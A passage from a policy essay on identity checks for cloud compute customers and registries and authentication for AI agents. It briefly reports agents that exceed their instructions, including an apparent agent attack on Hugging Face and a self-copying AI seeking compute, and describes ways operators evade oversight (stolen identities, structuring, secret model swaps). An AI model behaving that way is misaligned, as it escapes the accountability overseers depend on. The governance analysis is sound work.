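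The provider could apply the threshold using its billing records, without inspecting customers' work. Clouds bill for chips by the hour, so they already record how many chip-hours each customer uses and on which chips. A chip running at 10^15 operations per second performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law, would equal about 28 million chip-hours.

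Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which in this example means 14 million and 22 million chip-hours. The warnings give the provider time to complete the check. If the check isn't complete when the customer reaches the threshold, the provider should cut off access. Customers should rarely reach the threshold unexpectedly, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and customers usually negotiate them with a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it.

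This design makes sense for training but does not carry over well to agents. Egan and Heim explicitly exclude computing power used to run models. Judging by the earlier estimate for the Hugging Face attack, an agent fleet can do harm on a few dozen chips, and its owner would use far too little computing power to trigger the first warning. There is also no obvious reason for agent deployments to divide neatly into tiny and enormous ones.

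They also proposed combining their scheme with the broader identity checks the Commerce Department was already planning, which would fit agents better. Every cloud customer would face a light check, and only the largest would face the full one.

### What became of the American rules

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. In October 2023 President Biden added the reports on AI training and a requirement that foreign resellers of American cloud services check their customers too. The Bureau published its proposal to implement both orders in January 2024.

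The Bureau's definition covered any service on which customers could run software they chose, including small virtual servers and free trials. The server that runs the furniture maker's loop would have counted, and a sandbox host probably would have too. An inference provider that only returns a model's outputs probably would not, because its customers cannot install anything. Yet the Bureau read the definition as including services that only relay or speed up internet traffic. The i2Coalition complained that the definition lacked "a coherent and rational scope".

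Providers would have collected information from all their customers but verified only the foreign ones, because the 2021 order concerned foreign hackers. A foreign customer with a convincing American address might therefore have avoided verification. A rule about agents would have to cover domestic customers as well.

The proposal seems never to have become a final rule. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still described it as not yet enacted. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so the Commerce Department could presumably still return to the identity checks.

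Congress has approached the problem through export controls. In 2009 the Bureau said that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would mainly give the Commerce Department the power to control such rentals when the use of the chips "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Cloud companies would have to know their customers to comply with any controls that followed.

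The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the bill had not cleared the Senate by mid-November.

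The Bureau did not wait for it and published an interim final rule on November 19, 2026, which took effect at once while the Bureau collects comments. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to give Chinese or certain other foreign companies remote access above a set amount. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether they have such customers. If a data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the law presumes the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

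Some KYC for compute is therefore in force, but it checks nationality and ownership, and only at a large scale. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, some thirty times the 24 chips in the Hugging Face estimate. A data centre could satisfy its supplier by showing that none of its customers was Chinese, without learning whether any of them ran agents.

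Congress may soon add restrictions on Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act includes provisions against this remote use, in language that McCormick backs.

### What the check adds to a registry

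KYC links a registered agent to a legal person who can be held responsible. A fraudster can register an agent under any name if the registry accepts whatever operators enter. But if the provider has verified the account holder and compares that name with the registry entry, the fraudster has to deceive the provider too.

A KYC check cannot replace the registry, because its results stay in the provider's files. A varnish supplier that receives a fraudulent order from an agent can't look up the account holder and probably doesn't know which provider to ask. A registered identifier would at least let the supplier start tracing the account holder.

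The check could also keep out agents that try to become customers themselves. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They say providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities.

### How harmful agents get past it

A customer with a stolen or bought identity can pass the check. A real person with a genuine passport might have sold the use of their name for a few hundred dollars. Some respondents to the Commerce Department's consultation thought identity checks would be ineffective because serious attackers know how to avoid them. Shell companies create a similar problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their real owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

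Resellers put another company between the provider and the user. The Bureau's proposal treated American resellers as providers with duties of their own. It also required providers to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller was not running proper checks. The i2Coalition replied that the proposal ignored which companies actually have access to customer information. The November rule has the same problem, since the company that signs a contract may not be the one that benefits from the computing. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was a major and well-known Nvidia customer when it was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the allegations are true, knowing the direct customer was not enough to keep restricted chips from China.

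A check at sign-up also doesn't stop an attacker from breaking into a verified customer's systems later. Someone who takes over the furniture maker's server can run agents there, and the provider's records will lead to the furniture maker. The records are still somewhat useful, because the provider can call the furniture maker, who can shut the server down and look for evidence. But a rule that automatically held the account holder liable would punish the furniture maker for what the attacker did.

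Sometimes the account holder is responsible for an agent's actions but unaware of them. An employee may start an agent without telling anyone, or an agent may exceed its instructions while running on its operator's own account. KYC can't prevent this, because the customer's identity information is accurate. For example, OpenAI would have passed any identity check, but its agents attacked Hugging Face.

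Operators can also split their use across providers to stay under a threshold, as bank customers have done with cash for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people who wanted to avoid attention split their cash into smaller amounts over several days or banks. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime.

Structuring is harder for someone training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and developers prefer to keep them in one connected cluster. Agents are much easier to divide, because those that work separately don't need a fast connection to each other.

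Providers could compare their customer lists to catch this. Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, but note that regulators have accepted it for cybersecurity threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Comparing lists would expose an operator who used the same name at every provider, but it would miss one who used a different shell company each time unless the providers' identity checks had already found who was behind them.

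### What banking suggests about cost and results

Banks have the longest experience with KYC, and they have found it expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it includes much more than identity checks. It suggests that costs grow large when a duty covers a whole industry, but it is a poor guide to what a cloud company would pay per customer.

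The Bureau estimated that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, though the Bureau did not expect most of them to be affected. Of all the resellers, 99 percent had 500 or fewer employees.

It is harder to say how much KYC catches. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. This is discouraging, but the figure leaves out criminals whom the checks deterred, and it reflects the police work that follows as well as KYC itself.

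*Global Shell Games*, a study by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested identity checks more directly. They posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all, although international standards already called for such checks. If compute providers checked identity as unevenly, a determined operator would need only a few attempts to find a careless one.

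Enforcement seems to improve compliance. American regulators did little to enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also became more evasive. There seem to be no comparable figures for cloud companies. The Bureau's proposal would have produced some by requiring each provider to report every year how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

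### Privacy and competitiveness

Cloud customers often keep trade secrets and personal data on rented machines, and they may fear that an identity check will lead to inspection of their work. Egan and Heim say it doesn't have to. The provider already knows how many chips a customer rents, of which type and for how long. KYC only adds a verified name to that information, so a furniture maker can prove who owns it without revealing its stock figures.

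I think the reply is right about identity but does not settle what happens when the provider also asks what the customer is doing. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a stated purpose is difficult to verify, and some providers sell "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is running. A GPU cloud would still depend on what its customers declare about agents. Finding out more requires monitoring, which raises separate privacy problems.

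Identity data can be sensitive too. A dissident who rents a server to publish criticism of a government has good reason not to hand over a passport, and a large store of passport data attracts thieves. The Bureau would have allowed only staff who needed the records to see them, and it asked whether digital identification or other privacy-protecting technology could serve the same purpose.

Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acted alone, it could push privacy-conscious customers to countries with fewer checks and eventually weaken its own cloud industry. They recommend agreeing on common rules with other countries, and they expect the burden to stay low because the threshold would affect only a few customers of a few very large companies.

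That last argument does not apply to a rule about agents, which would have to cover people who rent a few dozen chips or fewer. Many of them can now open an account in minutes and would notice a delay. A light check for everyone, as in the tiered scheme, would keep the delay short but would also be the easiest kind to pass with a stolen identity.

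## Registering an agent and keeping its record accurate

A customer who has passed an identity check can then register an agent. The entry is easy to file, but it has to stay accurate while the operator changes the agent's model, gives it new tools and lets it start helpers that exist for a few seconds.

### The August 2026 proposal

The workshop that Hadfield and colleagues held in August produced a design in which an agent would register through a third-party registry. The registry would record the legal person responsible for the agent and issue a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), which the agent would show to the businesses it deals with. The varnish supplier would see only a meaningless string, not a name, but could ask the registry to trace the agent if an order turned out to be fraudulent. Hadfield and colleagues compare the PPID to a licence plate.

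The comparison to a licence plate doesn't quite fit the word "pairwise". Everyone sees the same licence plate, but in existing login standards a pairwise identifier differs for each service a person uses, so that two services can't match up their records. If agents' identifiers worked the same way, the varnish supplier and the timber merchant would see different strings for the same agent. That would be better for privacy, but a supplier who had lost money could not warn others by publishing the string it saw. Only the registry could connect the two strings, and the proposal does not settle when it should.

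The registry would also hold a more detailed profile of each agent. Hadfield and colleagues want every profile to include an "agent bill of materials", which lists the models the agent uses, the tests they have gone through and the company that provides the agent. The profile would also name the operator and describe what the agent may do and who approved it. Other fields could vary by industry, such as a short statement of the agent's goals.

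Businesses would decide how much of an agent's identity to check. A supplier might check nothing when selling one tin of varnish, but confirm that the PPID exists for a large order. A bank might ask for the field that lists the agent's permissions. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive data in escrow and release some or all of it only if the agent had caused harm, and only under due process of law.

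Hadfield and colleagues say that the design needs no new legislation or government body. Companies could begin by adopting existing and proposed standards that let an agent prove claims about its operator and carry narrow permissions that the operator can withdraw. That seems right for a voluntary registry, but a compute provider could then keep serving anyone who pays, registered or not.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives four reasons why voluntary registration will fall short. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it and had no chance to ask for its credentials. A deceptive agent can present false credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity. Many businesses would rather not check, because checking costs money and ignorance may protect them from blame. The paper therefore proposes requiring agents to present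 credentials when they do something economically significant, and requiring businesses to verify them. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) instead tries to give operators a reason to register. Basic registration gives an agent only a unique identifier. Standard registration records defined facts about the agent and gives its operator legal protections in return. For full registration, the operator must also post a surety bond, which is money set aside in case of a failure to pay, and accept a procedure for settling disputes. Werbach expects the resulting information to support an insurance market, which would sustain the system without government mandates. The furniture maker might well register to limit its liability, but a fraudster who never expects to face a claim gains nothing by registering.

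A legal duty could also follow once the voluntary standards exist. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) treats registration and identification regimes for agents as something the law should help build.

### What an entry contains

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose IDs for instances of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session. An ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any facts worth attaching to it. The first attributes they suggest are documentation of the system, a database of its past incidents, and links to any instances that the current one came from or started. They would attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company uses AI to operate critical infrastructure. An instance ID could therefore show which session placed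 an order without identifying the user.

A compute provider needs someone to hold responsible, so the operator's identity has to be in the entry or in a sealed record linked to it. The rest of the entry can be short, since every extra field is one more that can become wrong. The table lists the most useful fields and the people best placed to fill them in.

| Field | Best placed to write it | Needs to read it | What makes it wrong |
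|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and status | Registry | Anyone the agent deals with | A delay in recording a suspension |
| Operator's legal name | Registry, using an identity check | Investigators with legal authority | A stolen identity or the sale of the business |
| Emergency contact | Operator | Compute provider and registry | Staff leaving |
| Public key | Operator, after proving control of it | Anyone checking a credential | Theft or replacement of the key |
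| Model | Inference provider | Businesses in risky dealings | An update or a secret swap |
| Permissions | Operator | Banks, suppliers and others who rely on them | New tools or spending limits |
| Past incidents | Registry, using reports from others | Providers and investigators | Missing or malicious reports |

If operators fill in every field of an agent's record, they can enter anything they like. An inference provider already knows which model an account calls, so it could fill in the model field itself and update it for all its customers at once when the model changes. A GPU cloud would still rely on the operator to declare the model.

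### Counting agents that copy themselves

Suppose the furniture maker's agent starts three copies of itself to read three suppliers' price lists. They finish within five seconds, and the agent merges their notes into its own memory. There may have been one agent here, or four, or five if the agent with the merged memory counts as new.

Arbel and colleagues list six sources of this difficulty. Copies work together in swarms, and a group may include models from several companies. An operator can replace an agent's parts one at a time until none of the original remains. Agents can last anywhere from seconds to years. A copy may include only the model's weights or the whole memory as well. Even if there were a right way to count agents, outsiders could hardly apply it, because they can only guess from behaviour which agents share a goal.

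Chan and colleagues offer rules for when a deployer should issue a new ID. A saved session keeps its ID when the user reopens it. If the user asks for a second version of a reply and continues with both, each branch gets its own ID with a link back to the original. A new system assembled from several instances gets its own ID, linked to those of its parts, because the parts may keep running separately. Fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour) changes the part of the ID that names the system.

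A deployer can apply these rules only to changes it can see. A user can paste the text of an old session into a new one, and no link between the two will appear. A user could also combine two hosted instances in a program at home, and neither deployer would know.

The links can be useful where they exist. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that starts sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. If the telephone service records each caller's ID, the police can follow the links to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the internet addresses anyway, so in this case the IDs would mainly save time.

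Registering every sub-agent separately produces a lot of entries. Assume that a million operators run one agent each, and that each agent starts 200 sub-agents a day:

1,000,000 × 200 = 200 million entries a day

200 million ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 2,300 entries a second.

Computers can handle this volume. Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, answers more than 4 billion status requests a day (about 46,000 a second), according to a figure that Arbel and colleagues cite. But a status request only reads an existing record, whereas somebody has to make sure that a new entry is true. If one entry in 10,000 needed ten minutes of a person's attention, the registry would need more than 400 people checking entries eight hours a day.

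Checking the registry also adds a delay, which Arbel and colleagues expect to be 100 to 300 milliseconds. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work for agents that exist for only 20 milliseconds, and such an agent would be gone before the registry replied.

Blycha and colleagues accept the burden of separate entries. In their design, each copy or sub-agent must have its own entry, listed under its creator's, before it does anything. The operator decides beforehand how many copies an agent may make, how many generations deep they may go and which hosts they may run on. Separate entries give investigators the most complete record of which agent created which, but they also bring the total to the full 200 million.

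### One entry and many credentials

An operator could instead file one entry and issue its own credentials to sub-agents. The entry contains the operator's public key, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the matching private key. When the furniture maker's agent starts a sub-agent, the firm's software signs a credential for it with the private key. The credential lists the operator's identifier, the sub-agent's serial number and permissions, and an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away. A sandbox host can check the signature with a stored copy of the public key, without contacting the registry.

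If the registry held a million entries and each changed once a month, it would handle one update about every 2.6 seconds. The other design would add new entries 6,000 times as often.

The disadvantage is that the registry would have no record of which sub-agents existed. An investigator with a serial number would need the operator's log to find out what that sub-agent was for, and a dishonest operator may not have kept one. The compute provider could partly make up for this by storing the serial number with its own record of the job. Operators could also file a separate entry for each purpose. If the furniture maker had one entry for buying supplies and another for answering customers' emails, the registry could suspend the purchasing agent without stopping the one that answers emails.

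Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity that uses a similar arrangement, called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. People own it and AI systems run it, and it can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The owner gives a master key to a managing AI, which can issue tokens with limited permissions to other AIs. In their example, one sub-agent may inspect a home network's settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with the A-corp's credential as the A-corp's own act, so a victim would not have to prove which copy of an AI caused the harm.

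The A-corp is meant to provide two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties an AI's actions to a human through the register of owners. "Thick" identity picks out an AI agent with stable goals of its own, which the law could then deter directly, for instance by taking its money. Arbel and colleagues rely on competition to produce thick identity. They expect badly run A-corps to go out of business, and they expect the managing AIs to guard the A-corp's money and computing power and share control only with AIs that have the same goals.

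This is a prediction about an economy that doesn't yet exist, and a registry for compute providers doesn't depend on it. A named operator and a key can supply the thin identity a provider needs, without any need to let AI systems run companies. Arbel and colleagues also expect sellers of computing power to prefer A-corps, because a seller can sue one that breaks a contract, but that is a weak incentive for a provider that takes payment in advance.

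A-corps could also bring the counting problem back. Their owners would normally risk only what they had invested, so an operator might set up a new, poorly funded A-corp for every risky job. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and funding costs would discourage this, and that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little money behind it. Those costs would have to be substantial, because if an A-corp takes a few dollars and a few minutes to form, there could soon be almost as many A-corps as agents.

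### From enrolment to deletion

An operator should register an agent before the agent does anything. Blycha and colleagues point out that an agent registered later has no record of who authorised its earlier actions. At enrolment, the operator fills in its part of the record, and the registry compares the operator's name with the result of an identity check, ideally one that the operator's compute provider has already done.

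The operator must then prove that it holds the private key matching the public key it listed. The registry sends a random number, the operator signs it with the private key, and the registry checks the signature with the public key. Without this check, someone could list another firm's public key and claim that firm's agents as their own. Software can automate this check. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates easy to obtain, as a model for people who run agents without a deployer.

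The furniture maker would have to update its entry if it switched to another model or gave the agent access to its bank account. It might not notice other changes, such as an inference provider replacing the model but keeping the product name. An entry could also become outdated through no fault of the operator if it linked to documentation that the developer didn't update. Chan and colleagues noted that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks.

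Chan and colleagues recommend regular audits. A registry could also make entries lapse unless the operator confirms them every year. This would remove abandoned entries, though a dishonest operator would confirm a false one.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to deceive a registry. An operator registers an agent properly, builds a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one. The paper proposes two fingerprints to catch this. One includes a hash of the model, a short string computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. But the hash on record doesn't prove that the same file is still running, so the other fingerprint compares the agent's behaviour over time with what the registered model should produce.

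The behavioural check will probably have trouble telling a malicious swap from an ordinary update or a new task. A patient attacker could also leave everyday behaviour unchanged and use the malicious part only once. For hosted models, the inference provider's records are simpler and better evidence.

An accurate entry can still mislead. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can obtain valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost, so one person could run many agents that look independent. Verifying the operator behind each entry would reveal that the agents share an operator, unless the attacker had enough stolen identities. An operator can also lend its ID, or use it to obtain something for somebody else, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues expect some owners to refuse for fear of damaging the ID's reputation, but they see no easy way to stop the others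 from passing on what they obtain. No one seems to have published figures on how often any agent registry's entries are wrong.

If the furniture maker sells its business, the buyer may want the agent and its record of prompt payment. *ERC-8004*, a specification for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, makes each agent a token that its owner can transfer. This makes an honest sale easier, but a fraudster could also buy a well-behaved agent for its good name. Arbel and colleagues would let the sale of an A-corp take effect only once it appears in the public record, as with land. The record would also need the date of the sale, so that the seller remains answerable for what the agent did before then.

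An operator may ask the registry to suspend an entry because a thief has copied its private key, and the registry may also suspend one when it discovers that the operator lied. In Blycha and colleagues' design, withdrawing an agent's authority also invalidates the credentials of every sub-agent beneath it, and the system records how long the agents took to stop. The delay depends partly on how providers check credentials. A provider that consults the registry before each job will see a suspension immediately, but one that relies on stored keys could keep accepting a credential until it expires, up to ten minutes later in the earlier example.

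When an agent retires, the registry should close the agent's entry but not delete it, since a complaint may arrive months later. Chan and colleagues think the right retention period depends on what people use the agent for. The Commerce Department proposed keeping customer records for two years, and the same period would make sense here, because an investigator needs both the registry entry and the customer record to trace an agent to a person.

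### Who should run the registry

Arbel and colleagues favour a public registry. American states already register companies and could add A-corps, though a single federal registry would give everyone the same rules. A government can check entries against official identity records and punish people who file false ones. But agents deal across borders, so a national registry would also need agreements to recognise foreign entries. The proposed Federal Trade Commission registry would be public, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that the bill proposing it would also have NIST identify authentication standards.

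Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies will build most of what agents need, because doing so makes their products more valuable. Websites want to tell useful agents from spam, and AI companies want websites to admit their agents. The only job Chan finds that clearly requires governments is giving others a way to verify official IDs. For the rest, Chan thinks governments should monitor private systems and step in if they are insecure, treat some agents unfairly or don't work with one another.

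Chan also expects companies to invest less in protections against harm to society as a whole, since customers rarely choose a product for that reason. A registry benefits both customers and society. An identifier that gets the furniture maker's agent into a supplier's website earns back its cost, but keeping the records that would let a stranger trace a harmful agent two years later brings in little money, so private companies may well build the identifiers and neglect the records.

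Companies whose profits depend on agents also have a conflict of interest, and Dyson argues in *A critical and timely question* that they should not certify agents. Blycha and colleagues likewise want a registry independent of every company that makes or deploys agents, with duties to a court or regulator. They would let a state accredit such a registry instead of running its own. Their design also involves a commercial interest, because it uses protocols that the company Nooriam developed and currently maintains.

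Several registries could compete, which would keep fees down and avoid dependence on a single database. Large platforms might each set up their own. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, discusses this possibility in connection with a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over whether Perplexity's agent may use Amazon's site without permission. If each platform identifies agents on its own terms, it also decides who may act there. With credentials that work across platforms, a small firm would not have to register with every shop it buys from.

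If registries compete, dishonest operators will look for the one that requires the least information. Compute providers would have to decide which registries to accept, and a provider short of customers has reason to accept them all. Accreditation could set a minimum standard for registries.

Werbach proposes putting his registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls, which would remove the need to choose a registrar. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar works poorly for agents because they fork at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other. They prefer decentralised identifiers, which anyone can create from a pair of keys without permission.

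That deals with the speed, but it does not show who created the keys. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* explains that a blockchain can prove a certain key signed a transaction, but not that the key belongs to a particular officer of a particular company. Somebody has to check that outside the blockchain, and whoever does is acting as a registrar. Arbel and colleagues reject blockchains for A-corps because blockchains were designed to work anonymously and without governments, while an A-corp exists to show the government who is responsible.

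The most workable arrangement for compute providers is probably a few accredited registries that share one format and all have access to government ID checks. The private sector would build the registries, as Chan expects, and providers would still have a reason to reject a careless one.

### Surveillance

A complete registry would show who runs which agents, and its query log could show whom those agents deal with. Governments, thieves and advertisers would all find this information useful.

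The proposals protect against some of this. Under Hadfield and colleagues' design, a supplier sees only a pseudonym and the profile fields it needs, and the name stays in escrow. Blycha and colleagues want a "name-blind" register that does not reveal the content of agents' dealings. Arbel and colleagues are less consistent, because they compare the A-corp's credential to a credit card, where the merchant doesn't learn the cardholder's name unless a legal process compels the bank to reveal it, but also want a public register of owners. If anyone can look up an A-corp's number and find its owner, the credential hides very little.

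A pseudonym may not hide an agent's user for long. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activities can reveal its user, and that businesses could track an ID across the internet as they do with cookies. Pairwise identifiers, which differ for each business the agent deals with, make this harder, but a furniture maker who orders varnish through an agent must still give a delivery address.

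If every supplier asked the registry about every agent, the registry would also build up a history of the furniture maker's purchases. Credentials that suppliers can check with a stored public key avoid most of these queries. They don't hide the operator from its compute provider, which has already verified the operator's name and can connect it to the agent's registry number.

Somebody must also keep the list that matches pseudonyms to people, since the registry would be useless without it. Chan and colleagues point out that attackers could steal this list and that an overreaching government could demand it. Escrow moves the list to a neutral party, but due process protects people only as well as the local courts enforce it. A registry could split the list between holders in different countries so that no government could obtain it alone, but honest investigators would then have to wait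 for several courts to agree.

Registries may also collect more information over time. If some pattern of activity predicts fraud, businesses will want it included in the entry, and Chan and colleagues fear that this could lead to unfair rankings of users. They recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. Requiring providers to refuse unregistered agents would go against that advice.

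Lawmakers could reduce the intrusion by exempting agents that individuals run for private purposes, because these agents handle the most personal data and each person usually runs only a few. But an operator with something to hide would then claim that its agents were for personal use.

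## Authenticating an agent when it acts

Anyone can copy a registry number, so a compute provider, website or other agent has to check that a registry entry belongs to whoever is presenting it before relying on it. Most methods for doing this use public-key signatures.

An operator's private and public keys are a pair of very large numbers that its software generates together. To sign a message, the software computes a short string, called the signature, from the message and the private key. A receiver can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. If someone changes "20 tins" to "200 tins" in a signed order, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed this exact message, but not that the signer is honest or that the order makes sense.

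### One request from start to finish

Suppose the furniture maker's agent is ordering 20 tins of varnish on a supplier's website. It could sign the order using Web Bot Auth, a protocol that the IETF is developing. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the steps, which build on an existing standard for signing web requests.

The agent's loop prepares the order and passes it to separate signing software that holds the private key. This keeps the key away from the model, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing it. The software signs the supplier's domain name, the address of the order page and a hash of the order. It also signs the time, an expiry time one minute later, an ID for the key, and the web address of the furniture maker's key directory, a small public file listing its current public keys. All of this goes in extra lines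 at the top of the request.

The supplier's server reads the directory address and fetches the file over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy. The address alone does not prove who sent the order, because a sender can write any address, so the server uses the key with the matching ID to check the signature. It also checks that the hash matches the order it received and that the minute has not run out.

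Web Bot Auth has no registry step, so a registration rule would have to add one. The supplier would ask the registry whether the agent's entry is still active and whether it lists the same key or directory as the agent's request. Without the second check, a fraudster could sign with their own key and quote the furniture maker's number. The draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a file in which an operator can publish an agent's keys, purpose and expected request rate. The file could also include a registry number.

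Finally, the supplier decides how to handle the order. Meunier and Major recommend keeping three results separate: verified, invalid, and unverified. Unverified means the receiver couldn't get enough information to decide, perhaps because the directory was offline. The supplier might ship a verified order on credit, reject an invalid one, and ask an unverified customer to pay in advance.

An inference provider could run the same checks when the loop calls the provider's model. It could also compare the operator in the registry with the account holder, whom it already knows. Providers now usually recognise callers by an API key, a secret string that the customer's software sends with every call. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that an API key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it.

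### Signed web requests

A valid Web Bot Auth signature proves that the signer holds a key published at a particular web address. A website can then recognise the same agent on later visits, even if the agent has moved to another cloud or its operator has replaced the key. Older methods are weaker because anyone can fake the name a program gives when it requests a page, and an agent's internet address often belongs to the cloud company that hosts it.

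The signature doesn't show who operates the agent. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one web address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. A registry could fill this gap by verifying who is behind each address.

A signature may also identify a service instead of its user. To protect privacy, the draft advises using keys that stand for a company, role or bot rather than an individual. If one company signs for millions of customers with the same key, the varnish supplier learns which company's agent sent the order but not whose order it is. The draft allows signers to include extra information, so the company could add each operator's registry number to the part it signs.

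Agents that use a hosted browser can send two signatures, one from the agent's operator and one from the browser company. The second shows that the browser company forwarded a request with the operator's signature on it, but not that the operator authorised the company to act for it.

Someone who captures a signed request may be able to send it again. The protocol only requires the signature to cover the website's domain name, and a signature that covers nothing else works for any page or order on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, which would be far too long for orders. According to Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare recommends about a minute but does not check nonces, the single-use numbers that would expose a repeated request.

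Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. At a November 2025 meeting, several participants wanted a clearer account of the problem before going further (IETF, 2025). One of them, Jonathan Hoyland, warned that anyone could list someone else's public key at their own web address. The current draft, which the working group adopted on September 1, 2026, recommends but doesn't require that a directory prove it holds the matching private keys.

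Companies started using the protocol before then. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists OpenAI and an Amazon agent service among those that sign requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among those that verify them. All of this use is voluntary, and Lumar still describes the protocol as niche on the open web.

### Delegated access tokens

A signature can show which agent placed the order but not whether the furniture maker allowed it. OAuth is a widely used standard for granting that permission. An employee logs in to the firm's account at the supplier and approves the agent for orders of up to $500 a month. The supplier's server then issues an access token, a string that stands for those permissions and expires after a set time. The agent sends the token with each order and never needs the employee's password.

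The token proves that its issuer granted certain permissions. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. An extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) links a token to a private key. The agent must sign each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

Agents often pass work on to other agents. Another extension, token exchange, lets software trade one token for another, so the purchasing agent could get its sub-agent a token that only allows it to read prices. Attribit ID's *Security leaders* describes an IETF draft that would name both the user and the acting agent in the token. This works when one agent acts for one person. But NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* points out that if that agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, the record of who authorised what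 can become fragmented. NIST mentions another specification, Transaction Tokens, that aims to pass the original permission along the chain and narrow it at each step.

Researchers disagree about whether to extend these standards or replace them. NIST wants to build on them, since the familiar problems of shared passwords and excessive permissions cause much of the present risk. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that adapting them is not enough, because the standards' permissions are too coarse and the standards assume a single actor. A compute provider can avoid much of this dispute because it needs to know who is renting the machine, but not which agent made a minor request such as asking for a price list.

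OAuth is well established, and the Model Context Protocol uses it to control agents' access to tools, though some of the additions for agents are still drafts. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on keeping tokens away from attackers. But many people skip OAuth and give their agent a password, so the login looks to the website like an ordinary customer's. NIST notes that the FIDO industry group is in the early stages of developing credentials that would link an agent to its user.

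### Credentials issued by the cloud platform

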